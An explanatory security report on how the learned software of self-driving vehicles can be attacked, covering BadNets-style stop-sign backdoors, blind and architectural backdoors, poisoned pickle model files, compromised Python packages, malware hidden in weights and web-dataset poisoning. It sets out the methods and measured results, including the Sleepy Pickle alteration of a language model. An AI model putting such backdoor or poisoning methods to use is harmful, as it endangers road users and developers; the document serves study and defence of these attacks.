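# Malicious Code and Poisoned Data in the Learned Software of Self-Driving Vehicles

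## Which parts of a self-driving system are learned, and how can they be attacked?

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. Cameras supply images, lidar (a laser scanner) supplies distances, radar supplies the speeds of other objects, and an onboard computer turns these readings into driving commands many times a second. Engineers write part of the software as explicit rules. For the rest, they use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights to fit recorded examples. A learned component is a part of the driving software whose behaviour comes from this training.

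An engineer can read a hand-written rule and work out what it does, but cannot do the same with the weights of a large network. Anyone who can alter the training examples, the training code, or the stored weights can change how the vehicle drives, possibly in a way that ordinary testing misses. The more of the driving system is learned, the more of it is exposed to such attacks.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

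The traditional modular design processes each camera frame in four stages. As a car approaches a junction with a stop sign, perception detects the sign, the lane markings and the other road users, labels and locates each one, and tracks them from frame to frame. Prediction estimates where the moving road users will be in the next few seconds. Planning selects a manoeuvre (slow down, stop at the line, wait, go) and a precise path. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

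In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Dede, Naydenov and colleagues found machine learning mostly in perception. Convolutional networks, which pass learned filters over small patches of an image, detected and labelled what was in it. Prediction used both older statistical models and neural networks. Route finding used classical graph search, and control used feedback formulas that correct the gap between desired and measured speed or position. Learning for planning and control was "still in its infancy". The survey, written for the EU's cybersecurity agency and Joint Research Centre, relied on published research because manufacturers disclose little about what their cars contain.

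Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, now uses learned models for perception, prediction and much of planning. In the system that its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes, a learned encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. A learned decoder takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories. The model also keeps explicit lists of objects and road features. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That layer is also AI-based, so a defender has to ask where its weights came from too.

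Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further by developing end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy, the function that chooses the next action, inside a simulator. In one version, the simulator was also a learned model.

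In a modular car, a corrupted sign classifier can only report the wrong sign. The error affects braking if the planner acts on the report, and engineers can add a check before that happens, such as comparing the report with a map that records a stop sign at that junction. A pure end-to-end network doesn't separate perception from planning. Its training examples pair sensor data with driving actions, so a corrupted example can teach an action directly, and there may be no intermediate list of objects for a rule to check. A modular car will still drive through a stop sign if its planner receives "speed limit" instead of "stop" and no map or second sensor contradicts the report. Waymo objects to pure end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to understand, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo favours also suit a company with its head start. Waymo's objection concerns ordinary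 failures, and the company offers no measurement of how well either design withstands tampering.

### Where the data, code and weights come from

Most of the training data comes from the fleet. At Waymo, an AI "Critic" flags poor driving in the recordings, automatic labelling tools categorise them, and engineers retrain the models and test them in simulation before release. Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, according to remarks by its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, reported by the news site Teslarati. Data pipelines pick the most useful samples, and people can review only a small fraction of the data. Labels, the descriptions of each recording's contents used to train the network, come from employees, outside labelling firms or another model. A flaw in a labelling model spreads to every recording it processes.

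Developers supplement their own data with data from other sources. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes 1,727 hours of driving data for anyone to use. Some data is synthetic. For example, Waymo (2026) introduced a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar scenes for its simulator.

Developers also adapt pretrained models, which are networks that someone else has trained. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the documentation of an openly available driving model, describes a backbone of 8.2 billion weights from another NVIDIA model, Cosmos-Reason2, and a further 2.3 billion weights that generate trajectories. For an earlier version, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* lists training material that includes written reasoning traces, the Cosmos datasets and the company's proprietary driving data. Outside users cannot examine the proprietary data. NVIDIA counted more than 600,000 downloads by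 August 2026, a figure that measures copies rather than cars on the road, and it now offers a successor for commercial use. A carmaker that fine-tunes such a model, continuing its training on the carmaker's own data, may inherit faults from any of the earlier models or their training data. Companies that train in-house also build on other models. Waymo trained its vision-language component using Google's Gemini, and its cars run small "student" models that learned to reproduce larger "teachers".

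All of this also passes through ordinary software and hardware: open-source packages that load the data and run the training, servers that do the computing, and over-the-air updates that wirelessly send new weights to cars already on the road. Provenance, a verifiable record of where code, weights or data came from and who changed them, would have to cover every step.

### Adversarial inputs, poisoning, backdoors and malware

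People often use these four terms loosely, and the defences against them differ.

With an adversarial input, the attacker changes what the sensors record while the vehicle is driving and leaves the model alone. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier labelled it 80 km/h. Nobody had tampered with the classifier, whose weakness was a by-product of normal training.

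In data poisoning, which happens earlier, the attacker alters or adds training data so that the trained model misbehaves, sometimes in obvious ways. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) cites a previous attack on jointly trained models in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. An ordinary accuracy test would probably have exposed this attack.

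A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be an object, a pattern, a manoeuvre or an operating condition. Poisoning is one way to install a backdoor and editing the finished weights is another, so the two terms are not interchangeable. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data at deployment. That is true when the trigger is a sticker, which someone has to put up, but a backdoor triggered by heavy rain would not require the attacker to control the data at deployment.

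Ordinary malware that arrives with a model is executable code. It runs on the computer that opens the file or installs the package, and it may not change anything the network has learned. A backdoor can consist entirely of numbers in a weights file, so a scanner that looks for malicious code would not detect it. NIST leaves conventional attacks on computing platforms to conventional cybersecurity, but these attacks can also affect the learned software. Malware on a training server, for example, could alter the data or swap the weights.

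### The BadNets stop sign

The standard demonstration of a backdoor comes from Gu and colleagues at New York University. They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network. The customer specifies the network's structure, receives the weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private set of test images is high enough. A dishonest trainer can do anything during training but cannot add a separate trigger detector to the structure, so the detector has to be encoded in the weights.

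The researchers first tried this on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They then used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, divided into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They tested a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They added the trigger to copies of training images, labelled the copied stop signs as speed-limit signs, and put the copies in the training set with the unaltered originals.

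The originals are what keep the backdoor quiet. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the total error on all examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{clean}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong an answer is, $y$ is the correct label, $T(x)$ is the image with the trigger added and $t$ is the attacker's label. The first sum penalises any network that gets a plain stop sign wrong. The second penalises the answer "stop" whenever the sticker is there. Since an original and its copy differ only in the sticker, a network can satisfy both sums by learning to recognise the sticker. If it has capacity for one more feature, it can do this with little loss of accuracy on ordinary signs. The researchers found evidence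 of this in the sign network, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. In the digit experiments, a larger share of poisoned images made the trigger more reliable but also raised the error on clean images.

| Measure (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean images | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
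| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stop signs with trigger labelled "speed limit" | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The yellow-square network's average accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, so a customer who looked only at averages would have little reason to reject it. In the bomb network (middle row), accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points. A customer who checked each class might have noticed that drop if they had a clean network to compare with.

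The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence, but the test used only one still photograph and no car. A variant of the attack, in which the trigger was meant to cause any wrong label, provides a better control. A network without the backdoor still labelled 82.0% of the stickered signs correctly, so the sticker alone did modest harm. The backdoored network labelled 1.3% correctly.

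In the paper's last experiment, which bears on the pretrained models above, the researchers retrained the final layers of a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs, as someone who downloaded it unaware of the backdoor might. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network retrained from a clean US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor no longer produced a chosen label, but it still reduced accuracy when the trigger was present. The paper's headline 25% drop comes from a version in which the researchers had first amplified the neurons sensitive to the trigger. In that version, accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%.

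### Counting an attack's success

Researchers have since settled on a few measures, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test cases in which the model does what the attacker wants.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 ordinary sign images through a network and it labels 900 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The tester then adds the trigger to 200 images of stop signs, and the network labels 180 of them "speed limit", 14 "stop" and 6 "warning". The attack success rate is 180/200, or 90%. The six "warning" answers are wrong but don't count, because the attacker wanted "speed limit". If a network with no backdoor labels 10 of the same 200 images "speed limit", the baseline rate is 5%, and a careful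 study reports it. For a network that locates objects, the attacker might want it to miss pedestrians, so the tester would count missed pedestrians.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. Papers can differ in whether they divide by the size of the original dataset or the enlarged one, though the difference hardly matters at low rates. For example, adding 500 poisoned copies to 10,000 images gives a rate of 5% by the first method and about 4.8% by the second.

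An attack's success rate on single images also doesn't measure how often the car would commit a traffic violation, because a car records many frames as it nears a sign, and tracking or a map may override a few bad labels. Finding out what the car would do requires a closed-loop test, in which the software's actions change what it senses next, as in real driving. Waymo notes that in a replay of recorded data, the surrounding traffic does not react to what the car does.

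### What different attackers can reach

The BadNets trainer controlled everything except the structure of the network. Most attackers would control much less.

An attacker who can only alter data, such as a labelling firm or a contributor to a public dataset, depends on an honest developer to train the model and cannot be sure that the altered examples will be selected for training. BadNets changed the labels as well as the images, so a reviewer who opened a poisoned image would have found a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. An attacker who cannot change labels, or does not want to risk it, has to use clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example has a label that looks correct.

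Access to the training code, or to the server that runs it, is more useful to an attacker than access to the stored dataset. The attacker can add poisoned examples during training or change the training settings without altering the stored dataset, so inspecting it later would not reveal the attack. NIST counts third-party libraries, many of which are open source, as part of the training code.

Anyone who can change the finished weights does not need to tamper with the training data. People in this position include the host of a model repository, an insider with access to storage, and anyone who can tamper with an update on its way to the car. Abbasi and colleagues warn that edits to the weights may leave no clear signature in the data and can persist through later fine-tuning.

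An attacker at the roadside can show the vehicle an adversarial input, or the trigger for a backdoor that is already in place. Someone who has broken into the onboard computer can do far more. Abbasi and colleagues cite experiments in which flipping a single bit of a stored model was enough to implant or activate a backdoor. But an intruder with that much control may also be able to command the brakes directly, so the main advantage of a backdoor would be concealment.

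Access also limits how defenders can test a network. A carmaker that trained its own network can do white-box testing, which uses the network's weights. A buyer or inspector with a sealed computer can do only black-box testing, which uses inputs and outputs. They could test a BadNet on thousands of ordinary stop signs without ever trying one with the yellow square that triggers its backdoor.

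## How can malicious code enter through model files, packages and build tools?

A file containing a trained network's weights may also contain instructions that run as soon as a developer opens it. The packages that train the network and the tools that prepare it for the car's computer also run code. An attacker can use any of these routes to attack the developer's computer, for example by stealing passwords, or to change what the network does. Criminals have repeatedly attacked machine-learning developers' computers this way, but the evidence that an attacker can change the network comes from researchers' demonstrations.

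### Why opening a model file can run code

A program saves a trained network by converting the objects in its memory into a file, and loads the network by reversing the process. Python, the main programming language of machine learning, has a built-in file format for this called pickle. A pickle file is a sequence of small instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved objects. One of these instructions calls a function, because some objects need a function to create them. The same instruction can also call other functions, including ones that issue commands to the operating system.

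*Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, an article from the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that an attacker can easily add instructions to a harmless pickle file. Python runs these instructions when it loads the file, and the network can then work as usual. PyTorch, an open-source framework for building and training networks, saves networks in a pickle-based format. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch's loader has by default blocked functions not on an approved list, but older versions lack this default, and users can switch it off.

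The added code runs with the same permissions as the program that loaded the file. On a training server, that program normally reads the training data and writes the finished weights, so the added code could alter both. It could also copy any passwords and access keys it can read, which might give an attacker access to the company's code repository or the system that sends updates to cars.

Malicious code in the program that runs a vehicle's perception network could falsify the data that the planner receives. Whether the code could also command the brakes depends on how well the manufacturer has separated the programs from one another. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found exploitable weaknesses in this separation in ROS 2, the messaging software that connects the parts of many robots and some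 self-driving systems. Trail of Bits notes that an attacker usually doesn't know what kind of computer will open a malicious file, and that firewalls and restricted permissions can stop the code from doing much damage.

### What researchers found on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of trained models. For *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli listed its 555,755 model repositories in March 2024 and downloaded the 4,023 most popular. Of the 22,834 model files in these, 13,466 (59%) were in formats the researchers classed as unsafe. Most of the others used safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and a description of their layout.

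The 59% figure probably overstates the risk. It includes 2,357 files in the NumPy format, whose loader has refused embedded pickle objects by default since 2019. It also includes 1,919 files in ONNX, a format for moving networks between frameworks. The researchers' ONNX attack works only if the victim takes a command from the file's descriptive notes and runs it. Without these two formats, the unsafe share is about 40%.

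The researchers then added a harmless command to copies of 10,528 files and loaded them. The command ran in 10,096 cases (96%), and missing software libraries caused most of the failures. For the pickle-based formats, the rate was 95%. So an attacker who can replace such a file can almost always make it run code, although the experiment didn't measure how many files on the site were already malicious.

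The researchers loaded 12,973 files in an isolated environment and recorded the operations each one requested. Their tool flagged 86 files, and manual inspection confirmed 14 as malicious, roughly one in 930 of those loaded. Nine of the 14 gave a remote attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The others opened a web browser, listed files or printed a message, and the researchers suspected that the files' creators were just testing the method. None of the payloads the researchers describe changed a neural network's behaviour.

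Hugging Face's scanner flagged 38% of the files in unsafe formats, mainly because it checked only pickle-based ones. Most files in an unsafe format are harmless, so the other 62% were not missed malware. But developers could not take the lack of a warning as proof that a file was safe.

### Packages that attackers have compromised

A package is ready-made code that developers install instead of writing their own. Python developers get most of theirs from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish. Installing one package often installs others that it depends on, so developers run a lot of code they never chose. Haque and colleagues cite a survey that catalogued 107 ways to attack this supply chain and linked them to 94 real incidents.

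The 2022 attack on PyTorch exploited a clash of names. PyTorch's nightly build, an experimental version updated daily, depended on a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own index. If PyPI, the public Python package index, had a package with the same name, Python's installer used that one instead. An outsider registered "torchtriton" on PyPI, and between 25 and 30 December the installer downloaded the outsider's package for people who installed the nightly build on Linux.

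According to PyTorch, the package collected usernames, environment variables (settings that often include passwords), the keys that developers use to log in to other servers, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent this data out disguised as requests for internet addresses. The stable version of PyTorch did not include the package, and the code ran only if a program imported it, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch learned of the attack on 30 December and replaced the dependency. Wiz (2022), a security firm, reports that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, which victims had no way to check.

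The next major case was closer to driving because it involved the Ultralytics package, which provides YOLO, a family of networks that locate people, cars and other objects in images. Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the package had almost 60 million downloads. Attackers published four malicious versions between 4 and 7 December 2024, each of which mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer.

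The attackers got in by exploiting an already reported flaw in how the project used GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and publishes software from the source code on GitHub. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that they added their code during the build by tampering with a cache, a store of files that the build process reused. For the second round of releases, they used an old publishing token that nobody had revoked. PyPI could tell the two methods apart because the first releases had a signed record of how they were built and the later ones had none.

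*Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that users noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and that one user's processor was running at 100%. The malicious versions were still available for more than 12 hours, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024). A developer who reviewed only the source on GitHub could have missed the attack. The heavy processor use helped expose it, but code that slightly changed a network's weights would not have produced that symptom.

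In 2025, attackers changed the build instructions of many GitHub projects so that each project sent the attackers its PyPI publishing tokens. An employee of the security firm GitGuardian reported one of the altered projects on 5 September. PyPI (2025) cancelled the affected tokens and found no sign that the attackers had used them on PyPI.

The 2026 attacks did reach users. LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to different language models, had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. On 24 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of the package. The malicious code in the second version ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. The malware stole passwords and keys, tried to spread across clusters of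 servers, and installed a program that gave the attackers lasting access.

Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, reported the malware after it disrupted his computer. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) links the attack to a maintainer's compromised account. Five days earlier, the same group had compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Trivy's owner, Aqua, had replaced its credentials after a previous attack but had not cancelled all the old ones at once, so the attackers could have used one that still worked to steal the replacements.

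In October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again and released malicious code as version 1.107.0. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the code stole cloud logins, developers' secrets and AI access keys. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) traces the attack to a leaked key that nobody had revoked. The attackers could use the stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Requiring approval offers little protection if the same attacker can submit and approve a release.

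A driving team is more likely to use PyTorch Lightning, which organises the training of PyTorch networks, than LiteLLM. Its developer, Lightning AI, announced on 30 April 2026 that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to steal credentials. The cause was still under investigation on 12 May, according to OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026). *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, by the security vendor Safety, argues that someone with valid publishing credentials bypassed the normal release process. OSV's advisory lists the malicious package as "pytorch-lightning", but Safety found the bad versions only in a related package named "lightning", so developers who check their computers should look for both.

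Two other cases involved tools less closely related to driving. In April 2026, attackers used a flaw in GitHub Actions to publish a malicious version of elementary-data, a package for monitoring machine-learning systems, and it stayed online for about 12 hours, according to Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat*. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in November, attackers released two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for AI agents, within about half an hour, and that both versions stole logins.

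These accounts name very few victims, and none is a driving developer, but driving companies may be among the victims not made public. The accounts also don't report that the malware changed a network's behaviour, but stolen credentials can be used later. After the March attack on LiteLLM, Brett Leatherman of the FBI warned of further break-ins in the following weeks. If one of the stolen keys opened a driving company's data store, an intruder could poison the training data long after the company had removed the package.

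### Code that changes the network

Trail of Bits has demonstrated an attack, which it calls Sleepy Pickle, that uses malicious code in a model file to change the model itself. The weights stored in the file are clean, but when a program loads them, the malicious code alters some of them in memory. The firm tested the method on GPT-2-XL, a language model, and made it claim that drinking bleach cures flu. The malicious code increased the file's size by less than 0.1%.

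Comparing the stored weights with a clean copy would reveal no difference, because the change exists only in memory. The added code can also check the time zone or other features of the computer before it acts, so a model could behave well in the developer's laboratory and badly elsewhere. Any pickle file that the same program loads could alter the model, even if the model's own file contains no added code.

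Malicious code can also add a backdoor during training. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) demonstrated this with an attacker who could alter only the part of the training code that computes the loss, and who could not see the training data, watch the training or obtain the finished network. The loss is the error that training minimises, so an attacker who controls its computation can control what the network learns.

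At each training step, the altered code copies some of the current examples, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's label. It then combines two losses:

$$\ell = \alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$$

As in BadNets, the first term covers the ordinary examples and the second covers the triggered copies. BadNets stored the copies in the training set, but in a blind attack they exist only briefly in memory. The attacker also can't balance the two goals by trial and error. If $\alpha_1$ is too large, the network becomes less accurate on ordinary examples and the developer may notice, but if it is too small, the network may not learn the backdoor. The altered code therefore recalculates both coefficients during training so that the network improves at both tasks.

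In one experiment, a network that counted the faces in a photograph learned to identify particular people when a trigger was present. In another, a network that judged the tone of film reviews rated them positive if they mentioned a certain director. That trigger was an ordinary name, so the attacker did not have to alter the review.

Inspecting the stored training data would not reveal a blind backdoor, because every example and label is genuine. The backdoor is in the finished weights, so testing the network might reveal it, but reading the weights would not. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also added a third term to the loss to train the network to evade some detection methods. The clearest evidence would be in the training code or in a record of the calculations it performed.

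A backdoor can also be part of a network's architecture, the design that determines which calculations it performs and in what order. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023) by adding an extra route from the input image to the output, built from operations that ordinary networks also use. The route stayed nearly inactive on normal images but disrupted the output when a checkerboard pattern appeared. Because the backdoor was in the architecture, a developer could retrain the network from scratch on clean data and still have it.

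An inspector would find nothing wrong with the training data and could not detect the extra route from the weights alone. A safe file format wouldn't help either. Casey and colleagues point out that safetensors cannot store an architecture, so developers have to get it separately, usually as code. The customer in the BadNets scenario would have avoided this attack by specifying the architecture, but a carmaker that copies a published design might not.

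The checkerboard was a convenient trigger for the researchers, but Langford, Shumailov and colleagues later showed in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024) how to make an architecture respond to any chosen pattern. They also asked machine-learning developers to look for suspicious components in network designs, and the developers identified the backdoors in only 37% of cases. So reading the architecture can expose such an attack, but people often miss the backdoor.

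An attacker's last opportunity comes after training, when a compiler translates the finished network into a program that runs efficiently on a particular chip. Efficiency matters in a car because the onboard computer has limited power and must respond quickly. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues altered a compiler so that it added a backdoor to the program. The program then checked each input for a secret pattern, and gave the attacker's answer if it found the pattern and the network's normal answer if it didn't.

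The training data, weights and original architecture were all clean, because the backdoor did not exist until the developer compiled the network. Black-box tests of the compiled program would almost certainly miss it, because the pattern was so specific that it would hardly ever appear by chance. An inspector would have to examine the compiler or the compiled program to find the backdoor.

The trigger's precision also limits its use against a car. If an attacker used a printed sign, the car's camera would have to capture the pattern accurately in changing light while the car was moving. Feeding images directly into the car's computer would be much easier, but the attacker would have to break into it first. The experiments did not include a vehicle, so they do not show whether a compiler could add a backdoor that responds reliably to something on the road.

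### Malware hidden in the weights

Weights can also carry ordinary malware, because a large network has millions of them and small changes to each have little effect on its answers. *EvilModel* (Wang et al., 2021) hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB image classifier, and the classifier's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues developed a subtler method in *MaleficNet* (2022). They spread each bit of the malware over many weights as a pattern of tiny changes, much as some radio systems let several signals share the same frequencies. A program that has the pattern can recover the bit by adding up the changes. The method also adds error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the program repair mistakes. The networks kept nearly all their accuracy, and the malware scanners the researchers tried did not detect the hidden files.

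Malware hidden in a network's weights can't run by itself. When a car uses the network, its computer multiplies sensor readings by the weights but doesn't execute them as instructions. The attacker therefore needs a second piece of code, an extractor, to read the weights, reassemble the malware and start it. A malicious pickle file or package could supply the extractor. Defenders who can't detect the malware in the weights may still be able to detect the extractor or stop it from running.

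MaleficNet is an attack on the computer. Unlike a backdoor, the hidden file does not give the network a new response to stop signs or pedestrians, so testing how the car drives would probably not reveal it. If the malware ran on a vehicle, it could do only what the permissions of the program that extracted it allowed.

### Weaknesses in open driving software

Haque and colleagues looked for known weaknesses in three open-source driving projects. Apollo, led by the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware are designed for highly automated driving. Openpilot, maintained mainly by comma.ai, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead while a human driver supervises.

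The researchers searched the source code for risky patterns without running it, using Flawfinder for C and C++, Bandit for Python, and Semgrep for both. They also used Semgrep to compare each project's dependencies with lists of known vulnerabilities. As a second check, they made an inventory of components with a Microsoft tool and scanned it with Grype. For Autoware, they examined only the core repository.

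| Measure | Apollo | openpilot | Autoware Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ files analysed | 1,957 | 432 | 605 |
| C/C++ files flagged by Flawfinder | 424 | 227 | 25 |
| Python files analysed | 314 | 481 | 25 |
| Weaknesses reported by Bandit | 121 | 1,179 | 9 |
| Weaknesses reported by Semgrep | 71 | 57 | 7 |
| Dependencies scanned by Semgrep | 1,515 | 314 | 0 |
| Dependency problems reported by Semgrep | 91 | 1 | 0 |
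| Vulnerabilities reported by Grype | 84 | 3 | 0 |

Semgrep found no vulnerable dependencies in Autoware Core because it scanned none. The paper describes openpilot's 1,179 Bandit results as vulnerable files, but only 481 files were analysed, so the results are presumably individual warnings. Most concern poor error handling, a category in which Bandit includes every "assert" statement. Programmers routinely use these statements to check their own code, so the total is a poor measure of how easily someone could attack openpilot.

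Apollo's 91 dependency problems are more informative. Semgrep rated 15 of them critical and 37 high severity, and Grype's results were similar. However, the paper's examples are mostly JavaScript packages, such as ejs and loader-utils, which developers normally use to build web pages. A flaw in one of them could let an attacker into a developer's computer without giving the attacker direct control over a car.

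The most common serious pattern Semgrep flagged in the code was command injection, where text from outside the program could end up in an operating system command. It flagged 34 cases across the three projects. Semgrep also reported nine cases in openpilot under "deserialization of untrusted data", the category that includes unsafe pickle loading. The researchers did not try to exploit these weaknesses, and they warn that automated tools produce false alarms and miss real problems.

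The scans were also meant to find accidental flaws, and could not recognise a backdoor in a set of weights or a subtle change to a loss computation. A project could therefore pass them all and still train or load a corrupted network. Waymo and Tesla keep most of their driving code private, so outsiders can't run even these basic checks on it.

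## Who could poison driving data, and how much would they need?

An attacker can also poison a driving model by altering its training data before it reaches the developer, without running any code on the developer's computers. The data's source determines what the attacker can change. The altered data must also survive curation, in which developers clean the data they collected and discard most of it.

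### Recorders, labellers and insiders

A data logger is the onboard computer that stores the sensor readings and the driver's actions. An attacker who breaks into one can alter both the inputs and the labels, because an end-to-end network uses the recorded steering and braking as labels. But the attacker controls only that car's recordings, and the developer's selection tools will leave out most of them. A consistency check could also discard an altered clip, for example if the camera shows an object that the lidar missed, or if the recorded braking doesn't match the car's change in speed.

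Someone with no access to the car could put a trigger object beside a road the fleet uses. They would control the scene but not the label, which makes this clean-label poisoning. A consistency check would find nothing wrong, because the object is really there.

A labelling contractor usually can't alter the images but can choose which ones to mislabel. For instance, mislabelling every stop sign that has graffiti on it would make graffiti the trigger. Checking the labels against a second labeller's work or a map could expose the wrong ones, though two labellers from the same firm might both be dishonest.

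An insider at the developer may be able to change the recordings, the labels and the selection rules. If the insider adds poisoned clips after the last filter has run, no curation step will discard them.

A contributor to a public driving dataset controls every part of the examples they submit but doesn't know who will use them. A developer might drop those examples because they are near-duplicates of others or because they were recorded with different sensors from those on its own cars. This filtering isn't designed to detect poisoning, so a well-made poisoned clip could pass.

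### Web images behind a pretrained model

Carmakers that start from a pretrained vision model also depend on images from the web, and there are far too many of these for people to check. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the main ways of selecting them automatically. LAION, a family of public datasets, contains images that a network called CLIP scored as matching their captions. The developers of DINOv2, a vision model, kept 142 million of 1.2 billion web images because they resembled images in trusted collections. Either method would probably discard a random picture captioned "stop sign", but might keep a photo of a real stop sign with a small sticker on it.

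LAION's filter also runs too early to stop one kind of attack. LAION publishes a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of those sites' domain names have since expired, so anyone can buy one and put a different image at the old address. They called this split-view poisoning, because the user receives a different image from the one the dataset's maintainers saw. They calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

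To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They answered the requests with only an error message and tested poisoning on their own copy of the data. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a newly trained model give one chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of attempts. The attack affected a particular picture and had no trigger that worked on others, so it was not a backdoor. Because a car almost never records exactly the same picture twice, the result is better evidence that an attacker could tamper with training data than that one could control a vehicle.

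The second attack, frontrunning, relies on timing. Many text datasets use snapshots of Wikipedia, which copies its English articles twice a month in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot would preserve the edit even if a moderator removed it soon after. Carlini and colleagues used past snapshots and the speed of corrections to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits and noted that bans and limits on editing would probably reduce the figure. This attack matters to driving mainly through the text used to train vision-language models.

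Six of the datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. Checking them stops split-view poisoning but also rejects images that a website has merely resized. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes. Hashes also don't protect against a dishonest maintainer, who could publish correct hashes of poisoned images.

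Web addresses listed in datasets continue to go dead. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports that only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million image-caption pairs in one index could be downloaded, while *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports 11.49 million for the same index. An attacker may be able to buy the domain behind a dead link.

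For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release so that moderators could correct it. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

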